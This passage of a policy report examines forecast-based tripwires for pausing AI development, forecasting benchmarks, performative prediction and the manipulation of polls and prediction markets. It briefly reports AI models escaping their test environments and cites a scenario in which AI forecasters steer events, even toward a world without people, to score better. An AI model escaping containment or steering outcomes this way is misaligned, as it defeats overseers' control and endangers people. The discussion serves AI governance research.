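Each forecast horizon also needs its own threshold. A steady risk of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, so the monthly forecast would fall below a single limit of 5 per cent and the yearly one would exceed it, although both describe the same danger.

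The rule for combining risks matters just as much. Abaluck suggests that the headline number might be the largest of the separate risks. With a threshold of 1 per cent, five unrelated dangers at 0.9 per cent each would not trigger a response, even though the chance of at least one of them happening is 4.4 per cent. A rule based on the chance of at least one disaster would avoid this, provided the evaluators estimated how far the risks overlap.

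Continual updating is the main advantage of AI forecasters, but it also gives random error more chances to trigger a mistaken pause. Suppose a company's work is safe, but each day random error has a 1-in-1,000 chance of pushing its forecast above the threshold. If these errors are independent, the company has a 31 per cent chance of at least one mistaken pause in a year. With five such companies, the chance of at least one mistaken pause is 84 per cent. A regulator could require the forecast to stay high for a week before acting, which would prevent most of these pauses but also delay the response to a real emergency.

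The condition for resuming is one of the better parts of the proposal, because many calls for a pause don't say what would end it. But pausing doesn't by itself make the work safer. If a company pauses at 3 per cent and changes nothing, the forecast for resuming will probably still be 3 per cent six months later. The pause would end only if the company improved its safeguards, the rest of the world became better protected, or the evaluators changed their minds.

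### How well AI systems forecast

Abaluck's evidence that AI could do the forecasting comes from ForecastBench, a test that Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024. AI models estimate the probabilities of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Half of a model's score comes from questions taken from prediction markets and half from questions generated from datasets, with an adjustment for question difficulty.

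People have answered only one set of its questions, in July 2024, so Abaluck had to compare newer models with human forecasters indirectly, using two older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was included in 2024 and GPT-4.1 throughout 2025–26, and the two overlapped for six rounds in 2025. GPT-4.1's Brier score was better by a fairly steady 0.015, so he could place both periods on one scale.

When dozens of models compete, the winner of any round has probably been lucky as well as good. To correct for this, Abaluck used earlier rounds to predict which model would do best in the next one, and counted that model's score instead of the actual winner's.

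On this measure the improvement since 2024 was probably real, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. In June 2026 he judged the best models about as accurate as the median answer from members of the public and still less accurate than proven superforecasters. That ranking may already be out of date, because it compares models with people on a single set of questions from 2024 and the models keep improving. Abaluck's evaluators would also have confidential information that no superforecaster has, so their public ranking matters less than it seems.

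Beating every superforecaster on ForecastBench would not show that a model can forecast catastrophes, because errors about rare events hardly affect Brier scores. If the true chance of a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3 per cent and a model's forecast is 1.5 per cent, its expected score is worse by only 0.00014, about a hundredth of the gap between the scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That error would wrongly trigger a 1 per cent tripwire but would not visibly change the model's ranking.

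Abaluck recognizes that general accuracy isn't enough, and proposes testing the evaluators on events closer to the disasters. He would begin by checking whether inside information helps the evaluators beat public forecasts of, for example, when companies will release models and how well those models will do on tests.

Next he would ask for forecasts of warning signs, such as AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview, given the code for training a small neural network, made the training about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Evaluators could predict how much the next model would speed up the training of a larger network. They could also predict how well models will solve problems in a biology laboratory, or persuade people to buy a product or exercise. The evaluators would have to do better than superforecasters or prediction markets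 on all of these forecasts.

Security incidents short of disaster would be another good subject for forecasts, and the AI Office may soon have data on them. After AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments, the office asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken containment. With a full record of such cases, the office could score forecasts of how many would follow.

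These tests would tell us a lot about an evaluator, but they would check only the first part of its reasoning. Suppose it estimates an 80 per cent chance that a model will match expert virologists within six months, and a 2 per cent chance of a disastrous epidemic if that happens. Multiplying the two gives 1.6 per cent. The tests can show whether 80 per cent was a good forecast. But if the 2 per cent should have been 0.2, the final figure is ten times too high, and no laboratory benchmark result would reveal the error.

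In the biology studies, human forecasters misjudged both when AI would pass the virologists' test and how much it would help novices. Skill at predicting test scores would have done little to correct the second mistake.

### Measured capabilities as the trigger

The main alternative is to act on what a model can already do. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model shows a certain dangerous capability. Abaluck associates this approach with papers by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment. The EU code's tiers work in much the same way. The capability triggers that RAND recommends are milder, since they lead only to a review of plans.

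A measured capability is easier to defend than a forecast because the regulator can point to a test, and the company can repeat it and dispute the result. The biggest weakness of waiting for a measurement is delay. If a company tests every three months, a new capability will on average have existed for six weeks before anyone measures it, and the nine months needed to build protections start only then. The delay is longer if testers fail to draw out the model's full abilities, which the EU code lists among the uncertainties that a safety margin must cover. Abaluck adds that the most dangerous change might occur in a capability nobody is measuring.

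Capability triggers can also cause false alarms. A rule tied to the virologists' test would have applied to OpenAI's o3, although language models gave novices no clear benefit in the later trial. A tripwire based on a forecast of 1 per cent might have had the same problem, depending on which forecast the regulator used. The experts' conditional forecast from before o3 passed the test would have set it off, but the later survey's median would not have.

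The AI Act uses a still simpler trigger, computing power. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Companies know this number before training ends, so the rule gives early notice. But it covers more models as computing gets cheaper. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind. The threshold would also miss a dangerous model that needed less computing power.

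Forecasts can warn of danger earlier than tests, but with more false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 models in development will become dangerous within six months. A good forecaster raises the alarm for 8 of those 10 and for 18 of the 90 safe models. Only 8 of the 26 alarms, or 31 per cent, are correct. That would be accurate enough to justify starting on the protections early or sending in inspectors, but a poor basis for stopping all 26 projects.

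Company frameworks and Abaluck's tripwire also differ in who controls the trigger. Some companies' frameworks contain what the signatories call marginal-risk clauses, for cases where a company considers going ahead because a competitor has released something potentially unsafe. CADE reports that the AI Office told signatories in July that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. An if-then commitment with such a clause may fail just when several companies are approaching the same danger. Abaluck's tripwire would apply to every leading company within the regulator's reach, so none of them could loosen it by pointing to a domestic rival, though foreign rivals would remain a problem.

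For an ordinary release, regulators could use a forecast to determine when a company should start building protections and a test to determine whether it can release the model. The EU code already comes close to this, with timeline estimates for preparation and measured tiers for the release decision.

The combination works less well for AI that improves itself inside a company, because the danger could arise before there is a release to delay. Abaluck's case for acting on forecasts is strongest for this kind of AI, but the forecasts would also be hardest to check, because a timely pause would prevent the event that could have proved them right.

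## When acting on a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can affect the outcome it predicts, which is called reflexivity. The forecast is self-defeating if people's response stops it from coming true. For example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead to social distancing that keeps cases down. If people's response makes the forecast come true, it is self-fulfilling. A warning that a bank will fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money, causing it to fail.

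A government that acts on a forecast of AI disaster is trying to prevent the disaster, which would make the forecast wrong. Under some rules for when to act, any number forecasters publish would change the risk and make that number wrong. Other rules reward forecasters for exaggerating. Mathematical models show both problems clearly, but there is much less evidence about whether forecasts have already sped up or slowed down AI development.

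### A tripwire with no correct forecast

Suppose the chance of an AI disaster next year is 12 per cent if development continues and 2 per cent if it pauses, and a law requires a pause whenever the published forecast is 10 per cent or more. Any forecast of at least 10 per cent triggers the pause and lowers the risk to 2 per cent. With any lower forecast, development continues and the risk stays at 12 per cent. The forecaster therefore can't publish a number that matches the resulting risk.

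Suppose the government tightens its rules a little more for each extra point of forecast risk, so that the actual risk equals 12 per cent minus the forecast. A forecast of 6 per cent then leads to an actual risk of 6 per cent, so it is correct.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that feedback of this kind made economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a correct public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within limits and doesn't jump as the forecast changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the proof with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0 to 100 per cent, so the forecast is correct anywhere on the diagonal where the two are equal. Nobody can draw a line from the left edge to the right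 edge without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil. The tripwire puts a break in the line, because the risk jumps from 12 to 2 per cent when the forecast reaches 10, and the line can then cross the diagonal without touching it.

Even when a correct forecast exists, forecasters may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster must know how much people will believe her. If officials respond half as strongly as before, the risk is 12 minus half the forecast, so the correct forecast is 8 per cent. A forecaster who still expects the full response will publish 6 per cent, and the risk will be 9 per cent. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it is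 based on a very narrow class of data.

Trial and error can help if the response is weak enough. With the half-strength response, a forecaster who starts at 12 per cent and keeps publishing the latest risk will go to 6, then 9, then 7.5, and gradually approach 8. With the full response, she will keep alternating between 12 and 0. She also needs to see the risk that each forecast produces, which may be possible for common events such as minor AI incidents. But nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe after each forecast.

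Replacing the tripwire with a gradual response makes a correct forecast possible again, but doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the chance of a pause rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 9 per cent to 100 per cent at a forecast of 11 per cent. The correct forecast is then 9.5 per cent, which gives a one-in-four chance of a pause and an average risk of 9.5 per cent. A forecaster who wrongly published 11 per cent would make the pause certain and cut the risk to 2 per cent.

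A forecaster facing the original tripwire could also randomise. If she published 9.9 per cent four-fifths of the time and 10 per cent the rest, the risk would average 10 per cent, and anyone who checked all her forecasts of "about 10 per cent" would find them well calibrated. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that, with enough repeated cases, forecasters can achieve this kind of calibration no matter how abruptly people respond to the forecasts. He also shows that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the tripwire example, a random draw would determine whether the government paused.

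Self-fulfilling forecasts have the opposite problem, because several numbers can be correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that forecasts a run on a bank. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each turn out to be right. A newspaper that cares only about accuracy has no reason to choose the 10 per cent forecast, even though it would be much better for the bank.

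### When regulators read market prices

Economists found similar problems in central banking. Suppose a central bank promises to adjust interest rates until private forecasters expect exactly 2 per cent inflation. If it succeeds, they will all forecast 2 per cent whatever is happening in the economy, and their forecasts will no longer help the bank decide which way to move rates. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, showed that such strict targeting usually leaves no equilibrium in which people correctly anticipate the policy and the policy fits their forecasts. Looser rules based on forecasts often allow many equilibria, so nobody can tell which one will occur. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own model of the economy.

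*Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studies regulators and company boards that learn from share prices. A middling share price might mean that a company has a passable chief executive, or a bad one whom investors expect the board to replace. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect.

A market on AI disasters could have the same problem. For example, a contract might pay $1 if a disaster happens next year, and a regulator might want to pause development only if the risk without a pause is at least 10 per cent.

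| Type of year | Risk without a pause | What the regulator should do | Value of the contract if the regulator does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2% | Nothing | 2 cents |
| Moderately risky | 6% | Nothing | 6 cents |
| Dangerous | 12% | Pause | 2 cents |

A price of 2 cents could mean that the year is safe, or that it is dangerous and traders expect a pause. If the regulator takes the price as a sign of safety and does nothing in a dangerous year, the contract is worth 12 cents. But if traders bid the price up to 12 cents, the regulator pauses and they lose 10 cents on every contract.

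The regulator can avoid this problem if it has reasonably good information of its own. If its safety tests measure the risk to within four percentage points, a result of 9 per cent rules out a safe year, so the regulator can infer from a price of 2 cents that a pause is needed. Bond and colleagues found that, even though the traders in their model know the truth, regulators with less precise information may intervene too much or too little, and those with poor information cannot learn what they need from the price. A government therefore cannot use a market as a substitute for testing AI systems itself.

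A second contract that pays if the regulator orders a pause would also help. A price of 2 cents on the disaster contract would then mean danger if the pause contract cost nearly $1, and safety if the pause contract cost almost nothing. Bond and colleagues suggest this, and also suggest that the regulator watch several securities at once and publish its own information.

*The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets* (Siemroth, 2018) adds random trading to a model of this kind. The noise sometimes solves the problem because it hides part of what informed traders know, so they can keep profiting from it. The paper also finds that market-based policy tends to work better with measures that have a small effect on the asset's value. A disaster price is therefore likely to be more useful for deciding on extra inspections than on a pause.

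*Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) finds that a government should sometimes commit to limiting its reliance on prices so that they remain informative. These results concern idealised traders who understand the government's policy, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it would. They are still a reason against a binding tripwire and for treating a market price as one piece of information among several.

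### When forecasters gain by steering

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast has no effect on the event. Otherwise, a forecaster can also improve her score by pushing events towards an outcome that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

The same law requires a pause at a forecast of 10 per cent. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent without a pause and 1 per cent with one. If a forecaster honestly says 5 per cent, no pause follows, and her expected Brier score is 0.0475. If she says 10 per cent instead, the pause cuts the risk to 1 per cent and her expected score improves to 0.018, even though her forecast is now ten times too high. Her score improves because the pause makes disasters rarer and so easier to predict. The country therefore pauses even though the risk without a pause was below the law's threshold.

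Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows that this is a problem with proper scoring in general. In two simple models of influence, a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting dishonestly under any strictly proper scoring rule, unless the event is certain, impossible or has exactly a 50 per cent chance. Suppose an event has a 20 per cent chance, and the forecast moves that chance a fifth of the way towards the forecast value. Under the Brier score, the forecaster's best report is 10 per cent, even though that report lowers the actual chance only to 18 per cent.

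The danger depends on how much influence one forecaster has. A single member of a crowd of 1,000 can barely move the median, and Oesterheld and colleagues find that a market of many small traders ends up close to a forecast that comes true once published. Each member of a five-person panel has more influence, as would each of the handful of AI evaluators in Abaluck's tripwire proposal. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes an extreme case in which powerful AI forecasters that aim only for accuracy might prefer a world without people because it would be easier to predict.

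Changing the scoring rule can help in limited circumstances. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring report as close to honest as desired, provided there is a known limit on how fast the outcome changes with the forecast. However, the rewards become very uneven. If each point of forecast moves the outcome by half a point, keeping the error within one percentage point under their rule means rewarding accuracy roughly 65 times as much at 67 per cent as at 50 per cent. They also prove that no scoring rule can do the same for questions with three or more outcomes. A tripwire violates the condition for yes-or-no questions, because a tiny change in the forecast can move the risk by ten points.

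Chan's alternative is to pay forecasters a flat salary and penalise them if an audit finds that they misreported. This could work for staff whose notes and models auditors can inspect. It is harder to apply to a forecast of catastrophe, where an exaggerated number may look as plausible as an honest one. Chan also doubts that anyone knows how to impose such a penalty on an AI system.

### Forecasting the risk without action

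The obvious repair is to ask for the risk on the assumption that the government does nothing. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, show that this restores a correct answer if the forecast affects the outcome only through the government's action. In the original example, the forecaster reports 12 per cent without a pause and 2 per cent with one. Both numbers are correct whichever option the government chooses. Climate scientists already work this way when they forecast temperatures under different levels of emissions. (Forecasters must still estimate what a pause would cause, rather than what the decision to pause would reveal.)

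Once the government pauses, though, nobody can score the forecast for a year without a pause. In the example where the risk is 5 per cent without a pause and 1 per cent with one, a forecaster can claim that the risk without a pause is 10 per cent. If the government then pauses, the organisers score only her honest forecast of 1 per cent.

| What she reports | What happens | Expected Brier score |
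|---|---|---|
| One forecast, 5% (honest) | No pause | 0.0475 |
| One forecast, 10% | Pause | 0.0180 |
| Two forecasts, 5% without a pause and 1% with one (honest) | No pause | 0.0475 |
| Two forecasts, 10% without a pause and 1% with one | Pause | 0.0099 |

Splitting the forecast in two has made exaggeration more rewarding, because an exaggerated number, even 90 per cent, no longer lowers her score. Understating the risk is less safe for her, since the government then does nothing and the low number is scored.

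Hudson's solution is to score each forecaster by how far she beats her rivals. A safer world then improves everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by bringing it about. In one version, the government also promises to believe the most favourable forecast it receives for each option. If one forecaster puts the risk without a pause at 10 per cent and the other honestly puts it at 5, the government believes the 5 and doesn't pause. Because there is no pause, the organisers can score both forecasts, and the exaggerator's expected score is 0.0025 worse than the honest forecaster's.

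Hudson's main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is far from the case for AI catastrophe. A minister might also be unable to keep a promise to believe the most reassuring forecast of a disaster. Hudson recognises this and shows that averaging two forecasters' answers can work too.

Boeken and colleagues also discuss paying forecasters according to how well things turn out for the government, with a small bonus for accuracy. A forecaster who caused an unnecessary pause would be paid less. But the government would have to put a price on disaster, and nobody could pay or be paid after extinction. Their other method estimates the forecasting error from repeated cases, with at least two examples of each action. That might suit routine inspections, but no government will repeatedly do nothing about a possible catastrophe in order to collect data.

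If a government sometimes decided at random, as in the dice scheme for decision markets, organisers could score the forecast for inaction some of the time. Hudson notes that people often can't commit to choosing a sufficiently bad option at random. Some Covid forecasters instead looked only a short way ahead, before new health measures could make much difference. An AI regulator could likewise score forecasts of next month's incidents, though preparing for a serious danger may take longer than a month.

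### Why an averted disaster looks like a false alarm

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of an AI disaster in the next year at 12 per cent without a pause in AI development and 2 per cent with one. A sceptic puts it at 0.1 per cent either way. The government pauses and no disaster happens. The first forecaster had given this outcome a 98 per cent chance and the sceptic 99.9 per cent, so it is almost no evidence about who was right. It slightly favours the sceptic, even if the pause saved millions of lives.

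A pause makes the disagreement much harder to settle. The evidence would favour the sceptic by 20 to 1 only after about 156 years without a disaster, compared with about 24 if there were no pause. Meanwhile, the public can see the losses the pause caused but not the disaster it may have prevented.

Careless scoring would make this worse. If a platform scored the 12 per cent forecast against the quiet year, its author would get a Brier score of 0.0144 and the sceptic a better score of 0.000001. Platforms that weight people by past accuracy could then discount those whose warnings had worked. The organisers should instead cancel the question about a year without a pause, even though nobody would then learn whether the forecast was right.

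Testing an AI system during a pause can provide some evidence of whether the warning was justified. Investigators could check whether the system had the dangerous abilities that forecasters feared and whether its safeguards would have failed. Finding such an ability would support the warning, though it wouldn't prove that a disaster would have followed. If investigators found none, that would be better evidence of a false alarm than the absence of a disaster.

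### Do AI forecasts change AI development?

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at a regular rate. The semiconductor industry used it as a baseline for planning, which helped chipmakers, investors and governments coordinate research. Sarma and colleagues report that Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew that if they didn't keep up with the trend, they would fall behind their competitors.

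The chip industry's use of Moore's forecast is well documented, but the forecast's effect on the speed of progress is harder to establish. Chips were already improving quickly when Moore noticed the trend, and competition might have kept them improving without a shared target. The comparison with AI is also loose, because engineers could count the components on a chip and plan for the next doubling, while people still disagree about what "human-level AI" means.

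People often worry that forecasts of early human-level AI encourage companies to race. Suppose proper safety testing takes a year. A company that expects the decisive breakthrough in ten years can accept the delay, but one that expects it in two years may fear that a rival will reach it first. If every company has this fear, they all cut their testing and the breakthrough comes sooner.

Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts may speed up AI development by attracting money and talent, and that pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it. Public forecasts may also add little to what AI companies already know from their own unreleased models. A forecast that alarms a company might also persuade a government to require testing that the company was about to skip.

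Even if a mistaken forecast affects AI development, the effect could be too small to make the forecast come true. Suppose human-level AI would otherwise arrive in 2040, and a public forecast brings the arrival forward by three months for each year the forecast falls before 2040. A forecast of 2032 would then move the arrival to 2038, which is two years sooner but still six years later than forecast.

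If investment rose after a forecast of an early date, that would not be enough to show that the forecast caused the rise. For example, AI researchers' forecast dates moved much earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but ChatGPT came out in between and could have changed both the researchers' answers and investors' plans. A better test would look for changes in companies' spending, hiring or testing just after a forecast that surprised them, when there was no other important AI news.

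There is better evidence that forecasters take other people's responses into account. In the follow-up to the existential risk tournament, three worried participants lowered their estimates because of growing attention to AI risk. They were partly assuming that people would act. An official who relaxed because of their lower numbers would undermine that assumption.

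## Incentives to misreport and manipulate

Even a forecaster who wants only a good score may misreport when the forecast can change events. Many people who would forecast AI risk for a government also care what it decides, which gives them a simpler reason to misreport. The penalty for exaggerating a small risk is very small, in either a poll or a small market. Attempts to manipulate election markets have usually failed, but markets on AI catastrophe would lack most of their protections.

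### What a lie costs in a poll

A proper scoring rule doesn't account for anything a forecaster wants besides a good score. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) complained that most research on scoring rules ignored how people would eventually use the forecasts.

Suppose a campaigner thinks the chance of an AI disaster is 2 per cent, but reports 12 per cent because she wants strict rules. Her expected Brier score gets worse by the square of the gap, 0.10², or 0.01. If a tournament pays $100 for a perfect score and takes off a dollar for every 0.01, the lie costs her a dollar. If the question is one of 100, her average score gets worse by 0.0001.

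Small lies are cheaper still, because of the squaring. Exaggerating by one percentage point costs 0.0001. Now suppose each extra point in her report is worth as much to her as 0.002 on the Brier score, because it makes strict rules a little more likely. She then chooses the report p that maximises

0.2p − (p − 0.02)²,

which is 12 per cent. With half that interest in the decision she would report 7 per cent. Even a slight interest moves her best report away from what she believes.

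Deciding some cases at random, a remedy that *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) traces to earlier work on decision markets, works only on people who care about nothing but their winnings. The campaigner would still influence the 19 in 20 decisions that the government makes itself. The government could try to offset her interest by paying her more whenever it decides against her, but it would have to know how much she cares about the outcome, and doing the same for a company with billions at stake would cost too much.

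A large crowd is a better defence if the organisers use the median. If a hundred forecasters all believe the probability is 2 per cent but ten of them report 90, the mean rises to 10.8 per cent and the median stays at 2. But on a platform that lets anyone sign up, a company could open a few hundred accounts and shift the median too. Giving more weight to people with good track records would weaken that attack, since new accounts have none.

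### What it costs in a market

In a market, a manipulator has to buy or sell until the price moves. How much that costs is easiest to calculate when a program sets the prices, as the designers of the Pentagon's market had planned. The best-known formula for such a program comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. A trader who moves the price from p to r ends up with

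- b × ln(r / p) if the event happens
- b × ln((1 − r) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't.

The organisers choose b, the market's liquidity. The larger it is, the more money it takes to move the price. If the price starts at the true probability, q, the expected cost of moving it to r is

b × [q ln(q / r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − r))].

If b is $10,000 and the true probability of a disaster is 2 per cent, the campaigner pays $1,076 for about 19,000 contracts to move the price from 2 per cent to 12. She loses all of it if there is no disaster and makes a profit of $17,918 if there is one, so her expected loss is $696.

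If a trader pushes up the price of a contract on an unlikely event, another trader can profit by pushing it back down, but has to put up far more money than the first, because contracts that pay if nothing happens are expensive. If a company instead wants to hide a real risk of 12 per cent by pushing the price down to 2, the company has to put up more money than the traders who correct it.

| | Raising the price from a true 2% to 12% | Lowering the price from a true 12% to 2% |
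|---|---|---|
| Manipulator puts up | $1,076 | $17,918 |
| Manipulator's expected loss | $696 | $1,203 |
| Trader who corrects the price puts up | $17,918 | $1,076 |
| That trader's expected return | 3.9% | 112% |

It is much easier to keep a false alarm going than a false reassurance, provided somebody knows the true risk. A return of 3.9 per cent is excellent if the contract pays out next month, but over five years it is less than 0.8 per cent a year, and most people would do better with a savings account. Traders will therefore correct an exaggerated price if they know it is wrong, have plenty of spare money and will get it back soon. A false price for a distant disaster could last for years even if everyone knew it was false.

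If traders corrected the price every day, holding it at 12 per cent for a month would have an expected cost to the campaigner of about $21,000, which a lobbying group could afford.

Conditional contracts are easier to abuse. Suppose the contract covers the risk of disaster *without a pause in AI development*, and the government pauses when the price reaches 10 cents. The campaigner pushes the price to 12 cents, the government pauses, and the organisers cancel all the trades and refund everyone. She loses money only if she fails. Traders who bet against her earn nothing if she succeeds, so they have less reason to try.

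### Experiments with paid manipulators

*Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) summarises a laboratory test of manipulation that Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter published in 2006. Traders bought and sold an asset that could pay one of three amounts. The experimenters ruled out one wrong amount for half the traders and the other wrong amount for the rest, so the traders together had enough information to work out the answer. In some sessions, the experimenters also paid certain traders extra for a high median price. The other traders knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, and the manipulation had no effect on accuracy.

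A 2007 experiment by Oprea and colleagues added observers, who watched the market and guessed whether the asset was worth 0 or 100. The manipulators earned a bonus for each observer who guessed a target value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' guesses less accurate.

Deck and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to make manipulation easier. Eight traders each received a clue about which of two events had happened, and each clue had a two-thirds chance of being right. A separate group of forecasters watched the trading and divided a stake between the two events, putting more on an event the surer they were of it. In 16 of the 20 rounds there was also one manipulator, who knew the true answer and held a third of all the money. The experimenters ignored her trading profits and losses and paid her only for what the forecasters staked on the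 wrong event, up to $12.50 a round.

Without manipulators, the average price had a correlation of 0.69 with the best estimate from all eight clues, and 0.59 in a session where the traders had more cash. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02. Experienced forecasters did no better than guessing, and the novices did worse, tending to stake more on the wrong event.

The manipulators also made trading profits in almost 70 per cent of their rounds, although they had no reason to try. Ordinary traders lost 9 per cent of their money on average in those rounds. The manipulators' profits weaken the usual argument that losses will discourage manipulation.

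Unfilled orders stayed informative. Manipulators took part in 57 per cent of trades but placed only 22 per cent of the offers to buy or sell, and the forecasters who earned the most had watched the balance of those offers instead of the price. But a manipulator who knew that officials were watching the offers could presumably fake them too.

Each of these correlations comes from one session with one group of eight traders, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, the contrast with the earlier experiments is large, and differences in design plausibly explain it. In the 2006 and 2007 experiments, the manipulators bore their own trading losses, and because there were several of them, each had a reason to leave the expensive trading to the others. In 2006, everyone also knew which way they would push the price. The later experiment had a single manipulator, who had more money than anyone else,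 had nothing to lose, and pushed the price in a direction that depended on the answer.

*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theory in which manipulation helps because other traders don't know what price the manipulator wants. The more uncertain they are, the more an informed trader can earn, so more people find it worth becoming informed and the price can get more accurate. This couldn't happen in the experiment by Deck and colleagues because nobody there could buy a better clue. Traders could do useful research on next year's AI incidents. But research may not improve forecasts of whether a future system will escape human control, so the discouraging experiment is probably the closer comparison for that question.

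### Election markets and others

Attempts to manipulate real markets have mostly failed. According to the review by Deck and colleagues, political candidates have bet on themselves and gamblers have placed large bets at racetracks, without lasting effect on the odds. One research team moved election markets, but only briefly. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf studied a century of attempts to manipulate political markets and found that prices nearly always moved at first, then quickly returned close to their earlier levels.

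A much larger experiment is less reassuring. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that pushed prices at random in 817 markets and recorded the prices hourly. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, and an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price.

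Presidential election markets have thousands of traders, new polls almost every day and a known payout date. A market on AI catastrophe by 2050 would have few traders and a distant payout, and the best outside estimates, which come from surveys and tournaments, differ several-fold.

Manipulators can do harm even if they fail to move the price. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had people act as managers and make decisions using market prices. The managers made too little use of the prices when manipulators were present, and suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies when there was no manipulation. A company that wanted officials to ignore a high forecast might therefore only need to persuade them that activists had inflated it.

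Traders can also manipulate the outcome instead of the contract's price. Bulusu (2026), in *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds*, reports evidence of this from Stanford University and Singapore Management University. The price of bitcoin itself moved oddly just before five-minute contracts on it settled. Contracts on which company has the best AI model may be open to the same manipulation, since some settle by a public vote on a website.

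### Who would want to mislead a government about AI?

AI companies have the most money at stake. A company that expects a high risk forecast to delay its next model gains by reporting a low one. It would have the same reason to understate the risk when contributing to the industry-wide forecasts that signatories of the EU's code have discussed. If it tried to lower the price in a prediction market, other traders would find that relatively easy to correct, but the people best placed to know that the price was too low might be the company's own employees.

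Campaigners for stricter rules want a high forecast, and pushing a forecast up costs less than pushing it down. Other groups might want a high forecast for financial reasons. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post by a forecaster who runs Sentinel, a group that scans the news for signs of catastrophe, suggests that donors could commit $100 million in advance to responding to a billion-dollar AI cyberattack. They might release the money as soon as a trusted forecast of the attack reached 5 per cent. This would get money out early, but any organisation hoping for a share would want the forecast to reach 5 per cent. In the $10,000 market, raising the forecast from a true 2 per cent to 5 per cent would cost an expected $121.

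According to the same post, people can use forecasts "essentially as propaganda" without anybody lying. An organiser can ask leading questions and recruit forecasters who already agree with her. Scoring rules don't prevent this, because every participant may be reporting an honest belief.

Some people may give a number to show which side they are on. A low estimate might seem complacent to people worried about AI, and a high one might seem gullible to sceptics. This is most plausible in surveys that never score the answers. It is hard to detect, because someone who says 20 per cent out of loyalty gives the same answer as someone who believes it. Organisers could look for it by asking some respondents anonymously and others by name, then comparing their answers.

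Contests can reward extreme answers even among people who have no opinion about policy. For example, a contest might have ten unrelated questions, each with a 70 per cent chance of "yes", and a single prize for the best Brier score. If all 100 entrants honestly say 70 per cent every time, they tie, and each has a 1 per cent chance of the prize. If one of them instead says 100 per cent every time, she wins outright whenever at least nine of the ten events happen, which has a 15 per cent chance. The extreme answers improve her chance of winning even though they worsen her expected score from 0.21 to 0.30 per question.

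Entrants competing for a prize are usually tempted to answer zero on a question about a rare disaster. If the true chance is 2 per cent, someone who answers zero has a 98 per cent chance of beating everyone who answers 2 per cent. Paying entrants in proportion to their scores would remove most of this temptation.

Paying forecasters after the event can't give them a reason to report extinction risk honestly. A forecaster who believes the risk is 10 per cent can report zero and get a perfect score in every future in which she survives. Reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting other forecasters' answers, at least ties their reward to something that can be checked beforehand.

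Market prices for extinction can stay above zero even though buyers could never collect if they were right. Someone who sells a ten-year extinction contract at 10 cents has to put up 90 cents and gets back a dollar if humanity survives, a return of about 1 per cent a year. If savings accounts pay 4 per cent and the platform pays no interest, selling is worthwhile only at prices above 32 cents. Anyone who wanted to make a point could therefore hold the price at 20 cents, and even a trader certain of survival would have little reason to correct it.

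Markets on smaller catastrophes don't entirely avoid the difficulty. A reader commenting on the Sentinel post points out that a market on losing a tenth of the world's population would leave out the cases in which everybody dies, which the reader considers by far the most likely way to lose that many people.

### Trading on secrets

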